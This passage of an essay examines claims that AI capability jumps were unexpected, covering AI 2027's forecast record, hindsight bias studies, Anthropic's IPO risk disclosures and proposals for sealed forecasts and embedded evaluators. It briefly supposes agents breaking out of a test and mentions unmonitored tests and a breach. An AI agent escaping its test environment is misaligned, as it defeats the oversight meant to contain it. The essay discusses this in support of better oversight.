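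Their reply makes sense given how the score works. Suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at the start and 22% a year later, but later evidence suggests the true figures were 2% and 12%. The speedup gained 2 of the predicted 12 percentage points, or 17%, if measured from the original 10%, but 10 of the 12, or 83%, if measured from the corrected 2%. The authors predicted the rate of change fairly well but were wrong about the starting level, which is still a serious error for people trying to forecast when the speedup would become large.

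Grading the descriptions in *AI 2027* is even more subjective. Its authors rated most of them as on pace, including the claim that agents would be "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable". They admitted that other passages were already true when they wrote them. A commenter on Second Thoughts raised the more fundamental objection that the story describes two ordinary years followed by an enormous break, so predicting the ordinary years correctly is weak evidence about the break.

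### The forecasters are surprised in their turn

Kokotajlo's own expectations moved back and forth while he was grading the scenario. By the end of 2025, his median date for full automation of coding was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's report on Anthropic followed in November.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. That is a surprisal of at least 4.6 bits, more than Christiano's when an AI won olympiad gold. All of the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive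 in 2027.

In February the scenario looked about a third too fast, but in November it looked too slow on the measure that had scored worst. The November result may not hold, because it depends on METR's uncertain estimates. Naam found that progress on real research tasks inside OpenAI was falling further behind the scenario.

### Better informed, more optimistic, or both

Two people who compared many forecasts with the results reached opposite conclusions. Taylor judged 12 predictions about 2025 and found only one fully correct. In it, Gary Marcus predicted that no AI system would pass more than four tests from a list he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee. Most of the others overestimated progress, though Taylor noted that people who make bold short-term predictions are not typical. Benjamin Todd, who covered the 18 months to October 2026, found that almost everyone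 had underestimated progress except company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic.

The dates explain much of the difference between Taylor's and Todd's assessments. Amodei's 90% prediction was false when Taylor judged it and had probably come true by the time Todd wrote. Todd's period was also one of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always predicts "soon" tends to look more accurate. Musk would look better informed than Hassabis in such a period, even if he knew nothing that Hassabis didn't. Insiders show real knowledge only if they correctly predict which abilities will come early and which late.

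AI companies have sometimes judged the effects of models they had already built better than outsiders could. In August 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that AI was nearly doubling its pace of progress, while under Kokotajlo's model even a factor of 1.7 by November was very unlikely. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, knew the subject as well as anyone and tended to predict early dates, but he couldn't see Anthropic's data. This is the clearest example of an insider advantage in the record, though Anthropic was estimating a current effect rather than predicting a future one.

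AI companies show much less sign of an advantage in predictions made a year or more ahead. OpenAI did not foresee the progress in mathematics, but almost no one else did either. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for an AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, who had left Google years earlier, was one of the few people to predict the change. He said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

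Former OpenAI employees also disagree with each other. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, thought human-level AI was about a decade away, while Brundage expected AI that was clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027.

Amodei claims only rough accuracy. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress over the previous three years had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. A two-year error is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it is four times the length of a six-month prediction.

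The record supports describing insiders as both knowledgeable and optimistic. Their knowledge helps most with models that already exist. Their optimism shows most in the short deadlines that leaders give in public, where they also have investors and customers to impress. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. That correction would have made Amodei's 90% forecast accurate, but it would have made OpenAI's forecast of mathematical discoveries even less accurate.

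## How to judge a claim that a jump was unexpected

Anyone can check Amodei's forecast about code, because he made it in public and gave a deadline. Most people who say that a jump surprised them, or that they saw it coming, say so only afterward and have no record of what they expected. Some have a reason to prefer one answer, but even people with nothing to gain can misremember what they expected, and psychologists have measured roughly how large the error is.

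### How knowing the outcome changes the odds people remember

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of Fischhoff's 1975 paper, describes a study in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events. The accounts covered the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two patients in therapy. For each account, the students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes.

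Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the account. The other four each read an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of those groups. Students told no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3% among students told no outcome and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

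Learning an outcome raised the probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. It roughly doubled the odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

Doubling the odds of an unlikely event reduces its surprisal by almost one bit. In 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning an olympiad gold. If he had not written this down and his memory had doubled the odds, he would now recall about 15%, almost exactly Yudkowsky's estimate. An ordinary memory error could therefore have erased almost all the difference between two forecasters who had argued about the question at length.

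Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told another class the outcomes but asked them to answer as if they didn't know, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked yet another class to guess what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Anyone who asks today what OpenAI's executives should have expected before the Hugging Face breach faces the same task as that last class.

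Another of Fischhoff's studies, with Ruth Beyth, more closely resembles the situation of an employee talking to a reporter. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

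Later studies suggest that the average effect is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

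Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. The 2021 attempt, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than the reviews had found. FORRT records the smaller attempts from 2024 and 2025 as failures.

The 1991 review also found that hindsight bias depended on how familiar people were with the task, so we can't just subtract 10.8 points from what an AI researcher remembers. Its data suggested that the bias comes from how people think rather than from what they want to believe, so an employee who overstates how much she foresaw may be sincere. People don't seem to outgrow the bias either. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) reports it in children, adults and the elderly.

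Simply warning people about hindsight bias has had little effect in experiments. Asking them how things might have turned out differently works better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced the bias by having neuropsychologists give a reason for each possible diagnosis before judging how likely the correct one had been. Training with quick feedback can reduce overconfidence, a related problem, but an employee gets no feedback on a forecast she never wrote down.

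A company that remembers foreseeing its past jumps may also prepare badly for the next one. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that seeing the past as free of surprises may lead to many surprises later.

### With enough employees, somebody will have predicted it

Honest records can mislead too, if we see only the successful ones. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees makes ten independent predictions in a year, each with a 2% chance of coming true. An employee's chance of getting none right is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, and the chance of getting exactly one right is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%. That leaves a 1.6% chance of getting two or more right, so about 16 employees would do so by luck alone.

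A reporter who looks for people who predicted the year's events will find these 16. Each can show two dated messages as proof, and nobody will volunteer the predictions that turned out wrong.

A good record is still some evidence of insight. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 employees have real insight, so that each of their bold predictions has a 20% chance of coming true instead of 2%. About six of them will get two or more right, alongside the 16 who do so by luck. An employee with two or more successes then has about a 28% chance of having real insight, compared with 1% for an employee picked at random. With three or more successes, the chance is about 79%. These figures assume that everyone made ten predictions. Somebody who made 200 bold predictions would get about four right by luck on average, so we need to know how many predictions she made as well as how many came true.

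Predictions about AI tend to succeed or fail together. An employee who thinks everything will happen soon may get five predictions right in a year of fast progress because of that single belief, and so may everyone else who holds it. Those five successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### What a warning found afterwards is worth

After a failure, investigators and journalists often find a memo in which somebody warned of it. How strongly the memo suggests that the company could reasonably have avoided the failure depends on how often such memos also turn up after unavoidable failures. Suppose, again for illustration, that they turn up after 90% of avoidable failures and 60% of unavoidable ones. Finding a memo then multiplies the odds that the failure was avoidable by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to only 60%.

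Large organisations produce so many warnings that memos often turn up even after unavoidable failures. If each of 1,000 employees has a one in 1,000 chance of writing about a given danger in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

With the same figures, not finding a memo would be stronger evidence than finding one. A thorough search finds no memo after 10% of avoidable failures and 40% of unavoidable ones, so finding none divides the odds that the failure was avoidable by four. Someone who thought the probability was 50% should then put it at 20%. People rarely report this evidence because a search that finds nothing makes a poor headline.

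A more specific warning deserves more weight. A memo that names the missing safeguard and reaches someone who could add it might turn up after 30% of avoidable failures but only 3% of unavoidable ones. Finding one would multiply the odds that the failure was avoidable by ten, raising a probability of 50% to 91%. The emails from two OpenAI employees about unmonitored tests were closer to such a memo than to a general complaint about security.

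Fischhoff says in *Hindsight bias*, a later book chapter, that Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his experiments. He credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise. His own results suggest how this happens. Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of one detail, that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among students who read no ending. Similarly, a memo that looked routine in the spring can look decisive after a breach in July.

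### Who gains from surprise, and who from foresight

A company whose model has caused harm can use surprise as an excuse, because people blame it less for what it could not have foreseen. Claiming surprise is also good marketing, since a model that surprises its own makers sounds powerful. The claim also helps anyone who wants governments or companies to act quickly, including safety campaigners, because a danger that arrives earlier than expected leaves less time to prepare.

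A company that seems to know what is coming looks competent, and investors and regulators are more likely to trust it with a dangerous technology. Individuals build reputations in the same way. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to help his business. He answered that his concerns were genuine and that he expected to be right more often than wrong. That answer gave him a personal stake in appearing to have predicted later events.

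The same company may want investors to believe it expected a jump in ability and a court to believe nobody could have expected the damage, so we should consider who each statement was meant for. The most believable statements are those that make the speaker look worse to their intended audience, such as OpenAI's public admission that early signals should have led it to respond sooner. A statement that any company in the same position would make, whether or not it was surprised, is weak evidence.

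### Why a warning to investors is not a forecast

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that discloses the risks of investing in it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A month earlier, Wang and Soni (2026) of Reuters described a draft in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In their paraphrase, Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, and that these may go undiscovered until the models are in use and have caused significant safety incidents.

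Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* paraphrases the same warning with "could" instead of "sometimes". A reader looking for evidence of surprise would therefore miss the implication that Anthropic's or other companies' models have already developed abilities that nobody expected.

Neither version is a forecast, because Anthropic gives no specific ability, date or probability in this warning. Its lawyers had good reason to include the warning however likely they thought the event was, since shareholders can sue over an omitted risk that later comes true, while listing one that never happens has very little downside. If lawyers list a risk at 1% as readily as at 50%, its inclusion is almost no evidence of which figure they had in mind.

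Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock example of how lawyers might handle AI in such a document: there is "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". That sentence is true whether the chance of collapse is one in a million or nine in ten.

A long list of risks will also include some that come true. If a prospectus lists 100 independent risks and each has a 2% chance of occurring within a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In that article, Jay Ritter, a scholar of share offerings, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used only about 38 pages. The difference might reflect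 greater danger, more cautious lawyers or a desire to be known for candour.

The filing is also not a reliable guide to how worried Anthropic's leaders are. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought they were playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The State of AI, a news site, had noted before the filing that if Anthropic used the language its own staff use, it would give opposing lawyers a signed admission, but if it used milder language, Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk of extinction would contradict it.

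Given this warning, if a hidden ability in an Anthropic model causes an incident in 2027, the company can't say it had never considered the possibility. The warning would become a forecast if Anthropic gave a probability, such as a 20% chance that within six months of a model's release the company will discover an ability that would have changed the model's safety rating. After ten releases, readers could compare that figure with the results.

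### Six questions, in order

A claim of surprise is easiest to judge by first asking what exactly was unexpected, who did not expect it, and what trend or forecast it is being compared with. The next things to check are the record made before the event, the access those people had, and what they or their company did. This order saves effort because a reader needs to know whose expectation the claim is about before looking for a record of it.

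The table applies these questions to two claims from earlier cases. One is *The Decoder*'s statement that AI models were gaining cyber abilities "faster than anyone expected" in the spring of 2026. The other is that ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's staff.

| Question | Cyber abilities, 2026 | ChatGPT's popularity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly was unexpected? | The length of hacking task that models could complete | A million users in five days |
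| Who did not expect it? | "Anyone" | Most employees who guessed |
| Compared with what? | AISI's curve for earlier models | Usual guesses of 10,000 to 50,000, and a top bet of 100,000 |
| What record existed beforehand? | A March post by Anthropic researchers, pointing the other way | A poll, a betting pool and a message to staff, all known from later accounts |
| What access did they have? | Anthropic's staff had used the model for weeks | They knew the model well but had little evidence about demand |
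| What did they do? | Anthropic held a special safety review and recruited partners | OpenAI launched before a holiday week, and its servers crashed |

The cyber claim fails at the second question because "anyone" includes the people at Anthropic who wrote the March post. The April announcement did not surprise them, though they may have already seen early results. The claim also fails at the third question because AISI's curve was not a prediction.

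Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. This does not by itself show that the jump was unexpected, because a company can plan a leap over its previous model. The trend also needs careful reading, since moving the break point between Anthropic's two fitted lines changed the apparent acceleration from 1.9 times to 4.3 times. The evidence would support the narrower claim that the model's skill at exploiting flaws arrived about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

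The claim that ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI is the least well documented, because no outsider saw the company's internal guesses at the time. However, several accounts agree, and OpenAI acted as if it expected a small audience. The claim is also only about ChatGPT's popularity, not its abilities.

The answer to the last question is easy to misread. A company may prepare for an event it considers unlikely. It may also do nothing about a danger its staff have described accurately, as OpenAI did after the emails about its tests.

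### Recording forecasts before the event

Most claims fail because there is no record of what the company expected, though such a record is easy to make. An employee could write down a probability, a deadline and a test for the outcome, and the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the file, as Anthropic did with its reports on unrepaired software flaws. The file should include a long random string. Otherwise an outsider who guessed the wording could hash the text with every probability from 1% to 99% and see which hash matched.

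A company could reward honest forecasts by scoring its forecasters on their average surprisal, where lower is better. Suppose an employee believes that an event has a 20% chance. If she says 20%, her expected surprisal is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.72 bits. It rises to 0.92 bits if she says 5% to please her manager, and to 1 bit if she says 50% to sound the alarm.

Sealing forecasts does not by itself stop a company from revealing only the ones that came true. A company that seals 50 independent forecasts, each with a 2% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance that at least one does, and could open only that one. To prevent this, the company would have to number the forecasts and promise to open all of them on a fixed date, or give them to someone outside the company.

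Staff could also trade on the answers in an internal prediction market. A contract in such a market pays $1 if an event happens, so its price estimates the event's probability. Google started one in 2005. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company and found that they forecast better than the companies' own experts, although Google's prices were too optimistic. Noam Brown's colleague, who had doubts about OpenAI's olympiad team but declined to bet against it because he thought that would hurt morale, might have placed the bet in an anonymous market.

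Prediction markets work less well for dangers that a company can prevent. If the price implies a 30% chance that agents will break out of a test, managers may add a safeguard, and the people who bet on a breakout then lose money because it was prevented. To avoid this, a company can run two markets, one conditional on adding the safeguard and one on not adding it, and cancel all trades in the market whose condition is not met. Markets also need many informed traders, but only a handful of people may know the relevant results.

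A company could instead require forecasts before each large training run. OpenAI did a version of this for GPT-4's performance on programming problems and planned to forecast other abilities in later models. But no comparable set of forecasts has appeared for the olympiad gold, Claude Mythos Preview or the mathematical results of 2026.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to defining the next level of danger, along with tests for early warning signs, before training models that reached the current level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy no longer included those detailed tests by the time the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did set thresholds for the next level. Under the original commitment,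 though, outsiders would have learned in advance which results the company would find alarming.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wants companies to honour such thresholds even when they think a result should not count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to excuse the result. If a release depended on a low predicted risk, staff under the same pressure would learn to predict low risk. A company could reduce this temptation by separating forecasters from the people responsible for the release date.

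Forecasters can't predict a specific ability that nobody has imagined, but they can estimate how likely users are to find something important that the company's tests missed. Anthropic warned investors that this could happen, and its staff could base an initial estimate on the company's record with earlier models.

Placing outside evaluators inside companies is the remedy that has advanced furthest. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus confirms that Anthropic will do this unilaterally but wants the rest of Amodei's plan for a slower pace to apply to the whole industry.

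These evaluators mostly study models' abilities and behavior, but they could also keep sealed forecasts and check that the company opens all of them. Before each training run, they could ask a random sample of staff what they expect from the model. With 100 answers, the estimated share who expect a given jump would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. That would be far better evidence than the accounts of two dozen people who chose to speak to a reporter. But the evaluators depend on the company for access, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show how much control a company can keep over what they publish.

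Secrecy is a serious objection to all these proposals. Staff who are asked whether a certain model will pass a certain test by March learn that the model exists. A hash hides the forecast from competitors but not from colleagues who take part. Companies could restrict the most sensitive questions to people who already have access, but then they would learn nothing about what everyone else expects. If a company is publicly traded, a well-informed estimate of its next release date could also be valuable to anyone trading its shares.

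Legal exposure may be a stronger deterrent to recording forecasts. If staff put the chance of a breach at 5% and the company goes ahead, the forecast could become evidence against it. Courts in many countries are supposed to judge defendants by what they could reasonably have known at the time, but studies have repeatedly found that hindsight affects these judgments. A dated record showing that staff honestly considered a disaster very unlikely might therefore help a careful company, but a careless one would be safer without a record, and its lawyers may advise against keeping one.

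Lawmakers could bar AI companies' forecasts from use as evidence in civil suits for damages, as American law already does for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports. This would make staff more willing to write down what they fear, but it would also make it harder for victims to prove that a company had known of a danger.
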